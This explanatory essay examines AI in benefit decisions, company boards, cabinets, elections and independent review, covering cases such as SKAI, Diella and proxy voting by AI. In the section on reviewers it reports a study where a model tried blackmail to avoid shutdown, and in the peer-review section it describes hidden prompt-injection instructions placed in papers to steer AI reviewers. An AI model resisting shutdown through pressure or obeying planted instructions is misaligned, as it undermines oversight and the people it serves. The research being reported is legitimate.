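In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that automation could become lawful simply because a company had built its business around it.

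In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, had dropped the change from its first compromise text. A milder version returned in April. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) shows that the April text kept the prohibition and its three exceptions and moved the Commission's point about contracts into a non-binding recital.

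The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks on the final law will start once the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies.

This dispute matters more to loan applicants than to benefit claimants, because claimants have no contract with the welfare office. If the final law keeps the April wording, governments will be able to automate benefit decisions under the same conditions as now.

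### Discretion that a rule cannot contain

Data protection law is only one limit on agencies. In English public law, an official who has discretion must consider each case on its merits and be willing to depart from her own policy. Lawyers call failing to do this "fettering discretion". Sales warns that an automated system which applies fixed criteria to everyone may break this rule. He thinks that, for some powers, officials may lawfully use AI only as an aid, for example to raise "red flags" that an official then looks into.

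Under the *Carltona* doctrine, officials can make decisions in a minister's name because the minister answers to Parliament for them. Sales cautions against assuming that this extends to software. The 1998 Act removes much of this doubt for British benefits, but it requires an official to be responsible for running the computer, which is a weaker duty than being able to explain why a particular claimant lost a benefit.

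Consistency is one reason to automate these decisions. Sales notes that judges increasingly value policies that officials apply evenly, and that a person can sometimes insist on having her application decided under the published policy. Two claimants with the same earnings and rent should receive the same housing support, and software is more likely than a group of officials to treat them alike.

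His criticism of rigid criteria fits fixed-rule programs better than generative models, which can respond to unforeseen circumstances. A model could, for example, accept a late form from a claimant who had been in hospital. But this flexibility makes the problem of authority worse, because the model would be making exceptions to the law, and Parliament gave that power to an official who can be held to account for using it too generously or too rarely.

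Sales also wants humans to act as "safety-valves" in areas such as welfare and social housing, to produce a fair result when the ordinary rule does not. He also sees value in being listened to by another person. A claimant who loses will probably miss that, though one who receives the right amount of money on time may not.

### Where a disability claim needs judgment

The woman with arthritis can walk 200 metres on about two days a week. Her claim includes both routine checks and difficult questions. The table separates them and adds two questions that such schemes often have to settle.

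| Question | Usual evidence | Judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is she old enough? | Official records | Almost none |
| Does she live in the country? | Tax, housing and travel records | Little, unless she divides her time between two countries |
| Does she have arthritis? | Medical letters | Little, if the doctors agree |
| Can she walk 50 metres? | Her account, medical evidence, sometimes an examination | A lot, if she can do it only in pain or with long rests |
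| Is that true on most days? | Mainly her own account | A lot, because few records show it |
| Did she have a good reason for claiming late? | Her explanation | A lot |
| How much should she receive? | A fixed rate | None |

Legislation can narrow these judgments but not remove them. Under the regulations for Personal Independence Payment, Britain's main disability benefit for adults of working age, officials may count a claimant as able to do an activity only if she can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and within a reasonable time. The regulations define a reasonable time as no more than twice the longest time that someone without the condition would normally take. They don't define an acceptable standard, so an official must judge whether, for example, a woman who arrives at the shop in tears has met it.

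Robodebt shows that a decision can look like a simple calculation when it also depends on an unsettled question of fact. The benefit formula was mechanical once the agency knew what someone had earned in a fortnight, but the agency didn't know, so its program used an average instead. An entitlement is safe to automate only if the facts are as certain as the rule. A state pension that depends on age and recorded contributions nearly meets this condition, as does a payment to every family with a registered child. Even these need a person who can correct the records.

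### Language models in eligibility work

The best-documented use of generative AI in this field is in asylum claims, where officials decide whether someone qualifies for protection. The UK Home Office tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews and described the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes a case. About 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, so the Home Office removed them from the pilot.

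Officials still decided the claims, but a summary can leave out the decisive fact, as in the arthritis claim. In an asylum interview, that fact may be as small as the date of an arrest. The pilot measured time and obvious defects, but it would be more useful to know whether officials reached the same decisions with the summaries as without them.

In 2024 Nevada hired Google to build a generative AI tool for unemployment benefit appeals, Gizmodo reported that year. The tool would read the evidence and the hearing transcript, then draft a decision for a human referee to check. Officials expected this to cut several hours of work to about five minutes. A referee who conducted the hearing may already have reached a view, which makes the draft less dangerous than one the referee sees before forming a view. Still, five minutes leaves little time to compare a draft with a transcript. A factual error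 in the draft could also be hard to correct later, because Nevada's courts generally accept the agency's findings of fact if any substantial evidence supports them.

In these two projects, agencies use language models to read files and draft text, but do not let a model refuse a claim by itself.

### Automatic grants and human refusals

An agency could let software approve claims but require a human to refuse them. Most objections to automated decisions come from people who lose, and each of them would then have a named official to question. Pasquale and Malgieri would allow automatic awards only in urgent and obvious cases, but others might extend them to most claims.

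Parts of the American system already work this way. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional may do so. In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments. A clinician must make any refusal, but the clinicians work for the companies, which earn a share of the money that refusals save.

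The arrangement also changes what the official sees. Suppose 700 of 1,000 claimants qualify for an allowance. The software approves 600 claims, 12 of them wrongly, and passes the other 400 to an official. Those 400 include

700 − 588 = 112 people who qualify,

or 28%, compared with 70% of all claimants. An official who used to approve most claims will now refuse most of them, and she knows that the software has declined to approve each one. She may come to treat its silence as advice to refuse. The woman with arthritis would be among the 112, with a file that looks much like the other 288. The agency could reduce this effect by sending the official some claims that the software would have approved, without marking them, though this would slow those claims down.

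Quick approvals can do harm later if the agency takes the money back. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance with few checks, and the disaster began when it reclaimed the payments. An automatic grant protects people only if the agency treats it as final, except where the claimant lied or their circumstances changed. Any later decision to withdraw the grant is a refusal, so a human would need to make it. The same applies to an award at a lower rate than the claimant asked for, which a ministry might otherwise count as a grant.

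The agency would also have to limit how long people wait for a human. Otherwise, people with tidy records could be approved in a minute while those with fluctuating illnesses or missing documents waited a year without payment. Claimants would soon learn which answers lead to immediate approval, and a chatbot could help them write those answers whether or not they were true. The agency could check a random sample of approvals to measure how often false answers succeed, though this would slow the process somewhat.

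With these limits, automatic approval seems reasonable for benefits, where a mistaken grant mostly costs public money. It is less suitable where a grant puts someone else at risk. For example, a mistaken firearms licence may endanger the applicant's family, who took no part in the application and are not protected by a right to appeal refusals.

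## Votes in companies, governments and elections

Company boards, shareholders, parliaments and electorates decide by counting votes, so an AI could take part in their decisions without making them alone, as a benefits official usually does with a claim. The board of Kazakhstan's state investment fund has already counted an AI's vote.

### What a vote adds to advice

A board can ignore its adviser, but vote counters must include every valid vote, even if nobody found the voter's reasons persuasive. A vote also expresses the voter's own judgment or interest. Directors are supposed to vote for what they think is good for the company, while shareholders and citizens may vote for what suits them.

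Most kinds of voter also have to answer for their votes. Shareholders can sue directors, and the public can vote legislators out. Citizens are the exception because their ballots are secret, but they have to live under the government they helped to choose.

An organisation can make an AI's vote count just by agreeing to count it, but determining whose judgment the vote expresses and who is accountable for it is much harder.

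### Who may be a director

British directors must promote the success of the company, exercise independent judgment, use reasonable care and skill, and avoid conflicts of interest. American directors owe similar duties of care and loyalty, but under the "business judgment rule" courts rarely question decisions they made honestly, on good information and with no personal stake. A director who breaches these duties may have to compensate the company, and a British court can ban her from running companies for up to 15 years.

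In Delaware, where most large American companies register, every director must be a natural person (a human being). The UK Parliament passed such a rule in 2015, as section 156A of the Companies Act, but ministers have not brought the ban into force. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* activated only the power to make exceptions to it. Many commentators think British law is stricter than it is. For example, Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, by the lawyer Jenil Jain, claims that the UK has required every director to be a natural person since 2015. The government still plans to restrict corporate directors, but the timing is unclear, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform*.

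Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006, Part 10* (2006) currently requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person. According to the official note on that section, *Companies Act 2006, Section 155* (2006), once a company has one, any legal person, including another company, can also be a director.

A British company still can't appoint an AI as a director, because an AI system is not a legal person. But it could appoint a consultancy firm as one of its directors, and the consultancy could vote however an AI model recommended. The consultancy would owe the duties of a director, and it would need at least one human director of its own.

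### Vital's vote and its veto

In May 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment fund, said it had acknowledged a program called Vital as an equal member of its board, according to Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014). Vital analysed data on life-science companies and recommended whether to invest in them.

Sources disagree on whether Vital could vote. Business Insider's *Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board Of Directors* reported that it would vote on investments like the board's other members. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, also say it had voting rights, citing a 2017 report by the newspaper Nikkei. But Kole, in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, describes Vital as a non-voting member and says Hong Kong law allowed nothing more. The best evidence is from Dmitry Kaminskiy, the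 fund's managing partner, who told Nikkei in 2017 that Vital had observer status and no vote. The 2014 description of Vital as an "equal member" of the board was probably publicity.

Vital may nevertheless have had more power than a vote would have given it. Kole quotes the fund's managing director as saying that the board had agreed it "would not make positive investment decisions without corroboration by Vital". Vital was the sixth member. Suppose the five human members each vote for or against an investment, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of votes.

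- If Vital had an ordinary vote and an investment needed four votes out of six, Vital would change the result only when exactly three humans were in favour. That is true of 10 of the 32 combinations.
- Under the promise, Vital could stop any investment that at least three of the five humans supported. That is true of 16 of the 32 combinations.

The promise therefore worked as a veto. Vital could block an investment that all five humans wanted, but could not force one through. The humans could have dropped the promise at any time. In Britain, a director who rejected a sound investment only because a program disagreed might breach her duty to exercise independent judgment.

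Kaminskiy credited Vital with saving the fund from bankruptcy by keeping it out of "overhyped projects", according to Appier's reprint of the Nikkei report, *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. This is the fund's own account, and a cautious human with a veto might have had the same effect.

Later systems have mostly had less formal power. In February 2024 International Holding Company, a large listed company in Abu Dhabi, appointed Aiden Insight, developed by Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42, as a non-voting board observer. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, has had a system called Maia sit in with its decision-makers. Bana and Julka report that Lloyds, a British bank, is piloting AI in its board's work.

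### A voting member in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that a system called SKAI had become a "digital independent member" of its board, with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses the fund's documents, including board decisions since 2008.

By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items to decide. A manager at the fund said SKAI had voted in favour of almost every item, as the other members had, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). If the human members were nearly unanimous, SKAI's vote probably never changed a result. A record of near-constant approval also can't show how carefully SKAI judged the proposals. The fund could test SKAI on old proposals that failed badly, without revealing the outcomes.

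That same month, a Kazakh association of minority shareholders published a reply from the country's financial regulator, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* ("Kazakhstan finds appointment of AI as company manager unlawful"). The regulator said that only a natural person can sit on the board of a joint-stock company, whoever owns it, and that an independent director needs professional judgment and personal responsibility. The fund did not remove SKAI, and its website still listed SKAI as a board member in August 2026. Past decisions would probably survive a legal challenge, since the human members had a majority without SKAI.

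SKAI's independence is also doubtful. The government is the fund's only shareholder, the prime minister chairs the board, and a government ministry owns the language model. The fund's 2025 report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, lists SKAI as one of eight members but not as one of the four independent ones.

The fund introduced SKAI partly to make its governance more transparent. In November 2026 Kazakhstan's anti-corruption service detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive, on suspicion of corruption, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). The detention does not prove that SKAI failed, because a board member, human or software, can judge only what management chooses to submit, and the suspected conduct may never have come before the board.

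### Freedom to appoint an AI director

In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) proposes letting American companies appoint AI systems and organisations as directors alongside humans. Daeenabi argues that AI directors can help companies in ways humans cannot, that the usual justifications for requiring directors to be human fail, and that letting companies design their own boards fits American ideals.

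Bana and Julka point out that company directors depend for most of what they know on the executives they are supposed to supervise. A board could use an AI model to read every contract and invoice and find what the executives had left out.

An AI doesn't need a vote to inform a decision, since it could report the facts as a non-voting observer. Its vote adds something only if the humans would ignore good advice. Suppose most of a board's members are friends of the chief executive and always approve his pay. An AI member could at least vote against it, but he might influence who chooses the AI and writes its instructions.

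Daeenabi compares AI directors with organisations that serve as directors, an idea Bainbridge and Henderson proposed for American companies in *Boards-R-Us* (2014). The comparison is weakest on liability, because a firm in that role would have money to pay damages and a reputation to protect, while an AI system has neither.

Jain's reply in Bar and Bench starts from directors' duties under Indian law. He argues that acting in good faith requires honesty, and that exercising independent judgment means reaching one's own view. He thinks a model can do neither, because its output depends on its training data and on the aims of whoever deployed it. A model also has no interest of its own to put before the company's, and no court can find that it intended a fraud. He concludes that a model serving as a director would not be the responsible person the law expects in that role.

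Even if an AI director isn't tempted to enrich itself, as human directors are, its developer or operator could build their own interests into the model. A supporter's argument that the duty of loyalty exists because of that temptation, and that software without it doesn't need the duty, is therefore only partly right. Shareholders might accept the risk of such a model when they buy shares, or the company could insure against it, but employees and suppliers who are owed money would have had no say.

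A company could instead name a human who accepts liability for the AI's votes. But a sensible person would accept that liability only with the power to change a vote before it counted, which would in effect make the vote hers. Jain favours a similar arrangement, in which the AI is a non-voting observer and a named director is accountable for its role. He notes that Indian law already extends liability to anyone whose instructions a board habitually follows, so the people behind an AI system can be held liable.

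Human directors may still find it difficult to disagree with a model. German legal scholars suggest treating its output like an expert's advice, according to Freshfields' *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026). The board would have to choose the system carefully, give it a clear task, check that its answer is plausible and make its own assessment. But Freshfields warns that where AI becomes standard, a board might breach its duties if it decides on worse information because it did not use AI. A director who fears being blamed for overriding a model may treat its advice as a veto, even if nobody has promised to follow it.

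An Ohio bill, *H. B. No. 469* (Ohio General Assembly, 2025), would bar AI systems from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any company, partnership or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment. It would also deny AI systems legal personhood. The ban on AI managers could matter more than the ban on AI directors, because American limited liability companies often don't need directors, and some scholars think an algorithm could control such a company. The official *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) recorded no step beyond the bill's introduction on 23 September 2025. The bill will lapse when the 2025–26 session ends unless the legislature passes it first.

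### How investment managers vote other people's shares

Large investment managers vote on directors, executive pay and mergers at thousands of companies, mostly with shares they hold for savers. For years many of them relied on proxy advisers, firms that study each proposal and recommend a vote. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using proxy advisers for its American votes and rely on an internal AI system instead. The system gathers data on company meetings and gives recommendations to the firm's portfolio managers.

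The investment manager remains accountable for the vote. American rules require it to vote in its clients' best interest under a written policy, and mutual funds must publish how they voted. But a company that loses a vote may struggle to learn why. Sadowsky (2026), in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, argues that AI moves human judgment earlier, to when people choose the data, set the weights and decide when a human can override the result. These choices affect every later vote and are harder for outsiders to see than an adviser's published policy.

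Sadowsky gives the example of a board chair who shares a name with an executive from an old scandal elsewhere. An AI system confuses the two and marks the company as a higher risk shortly before its directors stand for election. The board sees only the result of the vote and has no analyst to call about the mistake.

The harm from such a mistake depends on how many shareholders make it together. Suppose ten investment managers each own a tenth of the company, and each has a 10% chance of confusing the two people and voting against the chair. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least six make the mistake and remove her is

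∑ (k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00015,

or about 1 in 7,000. If all ten use the same model with the same data, they are all right or all wrong together, and the chance is 1 in 10. Each manager is exactly as accurate as before, but the majority no longer protects the chair against individual mistakes.

Proxy advisers already created some of this danger because two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominated the market. If ten managers replaced the same adviser with ten different AI systems, their votes might become more independent. The gain would be smaller if most of those systems used similar language models.

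### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his government as minister for public procurement. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

Diella had much less legal power than its title suggested. Albania's constitution allows only a person who could stand for parliament to become a minister, and the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella therefore had no ministerial vote in the cabinet, and the decree did not transfer to it the legal power to award contracts. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and a publicity stunt.

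In October 2025 Rama said that Diella would "give birth" to 83 assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, to follow debates and suggest replies. Two months later a court placed the head and deputy head of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging. In early 2026 Anila Bisha, the actress who had lent Diella her face and voice, took the government to court, saying she had never agreed to appear as a minister.

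The investigation into AKSHI points to a weakness in Rama's plan. An official who wants a particular company to win can write the tender so that only that company qualifies. Even an impartial AI scoring the bids would then choose that company, and the award would look less corrupt than before.

In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates government announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies from January 2026. An advisory member can influence ministers, but only the ministers make decisions and answer for the results.

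### Candidates who promised to follow an AI

Each AI "candidate" so far has needed a human to stand for election on its behalf. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in greater Tokyo, with a robot on his posters and a promise to let AI guide policy. He came third with about 4,000 votes. Steve Endacott, a British businessman, stood for parliament in Brighton in 2024 as "AI Steve". A chatbot would discuss policy with residents, and he promised to vote in parliament as the residents directed. He received 179 votes.

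Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in the same year and said he would let a chatbot called VIC, built on ChatGPT, make all the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that an AI could not be a candidate because it was not a qualified voter. Officials let Miller run under his own name, and he got 327 votes. During the campaign, OpenAI shut down the chatbot for breaking the company's rules on political use.

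These promises work much like the one made to Vital. The human would hold the office and could break the promise on any vote. In some countries the law protects that freedom. Under Germany's constitution, for instance, members of parliament are not bound by instructions. A politician who obeyed a chatbot would still face the voters at the next election, but the shutdown of VIC shows that a private company could disable or alter the chatbot.

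### Delegates that predict a citizen's vote

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies collective decisions, has proposed giving each citizen a software delegate instead of having a few politicians vote for everyone. In a 2018 talk he described a system that learns a citizen's views from the data she chooses to share and predicts how she would vote on each bill. She could check its choices, correct it or vote herself. He wanted to solve an old problem with direct democracy, that few people have time to study hundreds of bills a year.

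Hidalgo later tested part of the idea with Gudiño and Grandi in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024). They used choices Brazilians had made between policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. They trained language models on some of each person's choices and had the models predict the rest. The models were right 69–76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This was also more accurate than assuming that everyone always prefers the policies of their own side's candidate. The models predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated people more accurately than those of others.

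More information about each person might help. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as each person. The model's answers matched the person's own about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, their answers matched their earlier ones about 81% of the time. Even an excellent delegate will therefore look imperfect, and a prediction counted as wrong may match what the person would have said on another day.

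Delegates can also make an electorate look more uniform than it is. In *LLM Voting* (2024), Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 180 people who had voted on which city projects to fund. The models' choices were less diverse than the people's, and changed with the voting method and the order of the projects on the list. Giving each model a description of the voter reduced some of these biases. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well predict votes better.

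An accuracy figure alone does not show whether delegates would produce the right result. Suppose 52% of citizens support a bill and their delegates are right 75% of the time, for supporters and opponents alike. The share of delegates voting yes is

0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.51,

so the bill still passes. Now suppose the delegates are right for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents. Overall accuracy is still about 75%, but the share voting yes is

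0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.46,

and the bill fails against the wishes of the majority. The different accuracy for different groups in the Brazilian experiment is therefore more worrying than the average error. Before anyone uses delegates for a binding vote, they should test them separately for each group of voters, and on bills where the groups disagree.

### Whether a correct prediction is a vote

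Suppose a delegate always votes as the person it represents would have. If a woman who never reads about a housing bill would have voted against it, her delegate votes against it. The count is the same as if she had voted herself, so someone who cares only about turning preferences into results may see nothing missing.

A neighbour who fills in a voter's ballot without asking commits fraud, even if he knows her well and marks the box she would have chosen, because the vote was hers to cast. Hidalgo's delegate, unlike the neighbour, would have her permission. Many countries already let voters appoint a proxy. A proxy who is told how to vote only delivers the voter's decision, but if she leaves the choice to him, she is trusting another person's judgment.

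A predictive delegate doesn't fit either description well. It is supposed to copy her judgment, not use its own, but it voted on the housing bill with her authority when she had made no decision for it to deliver. Whether her not having judged the bill matters depends on what people want from voting. She might have changed her mind if she had read about the bill, but a delegate that learns from her past views will tend to repeat them. She also can't notice a wrong prediction on a question she has never considered.

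As a reasonable compromise, the delegate could suggest each vote with its reasons and she could confirm it. She would still make the decision, but she could end up approving 200 suggestions in a row. She might do better to let the delegate vote on most minor bills and flag the few where it is least sure of her view.

Using software to predict a person's vote from their record is much less suitable for legislators. Voters elect a member of parliament to listen to the debate, bargain over amendments and explain her vote to the public, and the software would leave out that work.

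One person, one vote is workable because nobody can produce a million more adults before an election, but anyone with enough computers can run a million copies of a model. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had their own votes, a group could gain political power simply by making more copies. A country could avoid this by allowing each citizen one delegate and giving no software a vote of its own.

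Giving every citizen the same number of AI delegates would not guarantee equal influence. If ten million delegates run on one company's model, an update that changes 1% of their votes would change 100,000 votes, while each citizen would see at most an occasional odd choice. Delegates could also weaken the secret ballot, because each one would hold a record of how its owner thinks and votes. An employer or vote-buyer could ask to see that record, whereas a voter who marks a paper ballot alone in a booth can lie about how she voted.

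## Independent reviewers and decisions about legal personhood

Citizens may vote in their own interest, but no one may be a judge in their own cause. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. Nobody believed the shares had influenced him. In *Tumey v Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction for possessing alcohol because the mayor who tried the case was paid $12 only if he convicted. Neither court had to find that the judge had acted unfairly, because his financial interest was enough to disqualify him.

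A generative model might have a conflict of interest in deciding whom the law should treat as a person, because an AI system could one day be the claimant. The model owns no shares and collects no fees, so it might otherwise seem an ideal reviewer of people's decisions, including those about legal personhood.

### What makes a reviewer independent

An independent reviewer has no stake in the outcome and no tie to whoever made the first decision. She must also be free to reach a different result and have the power to find out what happened. American rules for employer health plans require much of this. When a patient appeals a plan's refusal to pay for treatment, the reviewer may not be the person who refused or that person's subordinate, and may not defer to the refusal. The plan also may not base a reviewer's pay or promotion on how likely she is to support refusals.

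The company that runs a review model has a financial interest in its decisions, even though the model itself isn't paid. An insurer could test five versions of a model and keep the one that upheld the most refusals, which would bias the reviews even if the model had no motive of its own. Models can also act as though they had a stake in their own survival. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues had models handle a fictional company's email, where the models learned that an executive planned to shut them down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options, and a review office would be very different, but it would still be unwise to tell a reviewing model that it will be replaced if it overturns too many decisions.

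As with an AI court, a reviewing model is free to disagree with the ministry it reviews only if the ministry does not write its instructions. An outside body could test this by running the model on the claimant's evidence with and without the refusal letter and checking whether the letter changes the result.

A reviewer, whether human or machine, that sees only what the first decision-maker chose to send is not independent. The power to investigate matters most when the file is wrong. A model that saw only the incomplete summary of the arthritis claim could reason perfectly and still uphold the refusal. It would need the interview recording and a way to question the claimant and her doctor. Current AI systems can request documents and ask follow-up questions, so their ability to investigate depends mainly on what the law lets the reviewer demand.

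### When the reviewer repeats the mistake

A second opinion is worth most when the second reader makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one model decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, and a second model with the same error rate then decides them again. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will repeat about

50 × 5% = 2.5

of the first model's errors. If the models are similar, it might repeat 30. They would then agree on 960 claims instead of about 905, so an office that took agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the worse arrangement more.

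In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. The errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated, even when different companies had built the models. Buying the reviewing model from another developer therefore makes a review less independent than an office might expect.

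If the same model does both jobs, it may also fail to notice its own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 models identical mistakes, presented either as the user's or as part of the model's own answer. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their "own" mistakes that they could correct when attributed to the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this gap. The models could therefore find the errors but did not check for them. Training or a better prompt may fix this.

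Models also tend to rate their own writing highly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own text from text by other models and people 73.5% of the time. Training models to recognise their own text better also increased their preference for it. Removing the author's name from a decision may therefore not hide who wrote it.

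A model's preference for its own writing could decide real cases. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated recruitment in 24 occupations. Applicants whose CVs were written by the model doing the screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. A claimant who wrote her own appeal might be at a similar disadvantage if the reviewing model had drafted the refusal letter.

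Some of a model's preference for its own answers is deserved, because a strong model often writes the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated deserved preference from bias by using questions with known answers. Stronger models were right more often when they preferred their own answers, but they still tended to favour their own answer when it was wrong. Having them reason at length before judging reduced this tendency. None of these studies tested a model on appeals against its own rulings. An office could run that test at little expense by giving a model refusals known to be wrong, half of them its own, and comparing how many of each kind it overturned.

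Human reviewers who work in the same office and take the same training course also share mistakes. But their experience and temperament differ naturally, whereas an office that uses models has to create that variety and check that it exists.

### Refusals by health insurers

American patients whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment can usually appeal to the insurer and then to an outside organisation whose decision binds the insurer, but few do. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*, KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, counted 3.2 million refusals by private insurers that cover older and disabled people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those.

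People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the unchallenged refusals were probably correct more often. But if even a fifth of those 2.8 million were wrong, about 565,000 wrong refusals went unchallenged, while insurers corrected about 306,000 on appeal.

Several states have responded to insurers' use of AI by specifying who may refuse coverage on medical grounds. California allows only qualified professionals to make these refusals and requires any AI tool to consider the patient's own medical history, not just group data. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent medical judgment.

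These laws ensure that the person who refuses a claim is competent and identifiable, but they don't ensure her independence, because she normally works for the insurer. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months. A computer program had matched each treatment against a list of approved diagnoses, and the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment. A licensed doctor had signed every refusal, so a rule that only doctors may refuse claims would not by itself have prevented this.

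The outside organisations come closer to independence. Under federal standards, they may not receive financial incentives tied to how often they uphold refusals, and insurers must spread cases among several of them. Patients whose cases reach them get a medically trained reviewer who does not work for the insurer, but few cases get that far.

A model could help most by finding cases that deserve a human reviewer. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a knee operation because the patient has not tried physiotherapy, but page 31 of her records lists twelve sessions. A model could compare the stated reason with the records, quote page 31 and send the file to an outside doctor without waiting for the patient to appeal. A mistaken referral would take a few minutes of the doctor's time. A patient whose case is not referred can still appeal, so the lack of a referral must not count against her.

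The outside organisation would have to run this check itself, on the original records. An insurer that ran it would have a financial reason to choose a model that found few contradictions.

### Peer review in science

Scientists also depend on independent review. Funders and journals ask other experts in the field to judge proposals and papers, usually anonymously. These experts are often the author's competitors and may be slow to approve a rival's result. A model has the advantage of having no career to advance, but it may favour a paper it helped to write. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had models and people choose between descriptions of products, films and scientific papers. The models chose descriptions written by language models more often than people did.

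Research funders were early to restrict the use of AI in peer review. In June 2023 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques. Confidentiality was a central reason, because a reviewer who pastes an unpublished idea into a chatbot discloses it to the company that runs the chatbot. The National Science Foundation later told its reviewers not to upload proposals to tools it had not approved. A funder could avoid the confidentiality problem by running a model on its own computers, but it would still have to check whether the model favoured certain kinds of work.

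Machine learning conferences, whose reviewers know the tools best, have had trouble enforcing such limits. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that models wrote the entire text of 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large conference. In 2026 another conference, ICML, let some reviewers use models for limited help and had others agree to use none. To catch violations, the organisers hid instructions in the papers that made a model insert particular phrases into its review. They rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the agreement. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers in which authors had hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive.

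The most promising use of AI in peer review so far leaves the judgment to people. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) gave randomly selected reviewers comments on their draft reviews from a system of language models. The system pointed out vague criticism and questions that the paper already answered. About 27% of these reviewers revised their reviews. A model can also flag a number in a paper's summary that differs from the one in its table. A reviewer can check this in a minute, but can't easily check a model's opinion that the work is unoriginal.

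### Two different questions about persons

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Legislators create companies and other "fictional" persons because they are useful, and can abolish them. Human beings are "natural" persons, whose basic rights rest on facts about them that the law recognises but does not create. Either status could be proposed for an AI system. Fictional personhood might be useful so that the system could own property from which people it harmed could collect damages. Natural personhood might be proposed on the grounds that the system's suffering matters.

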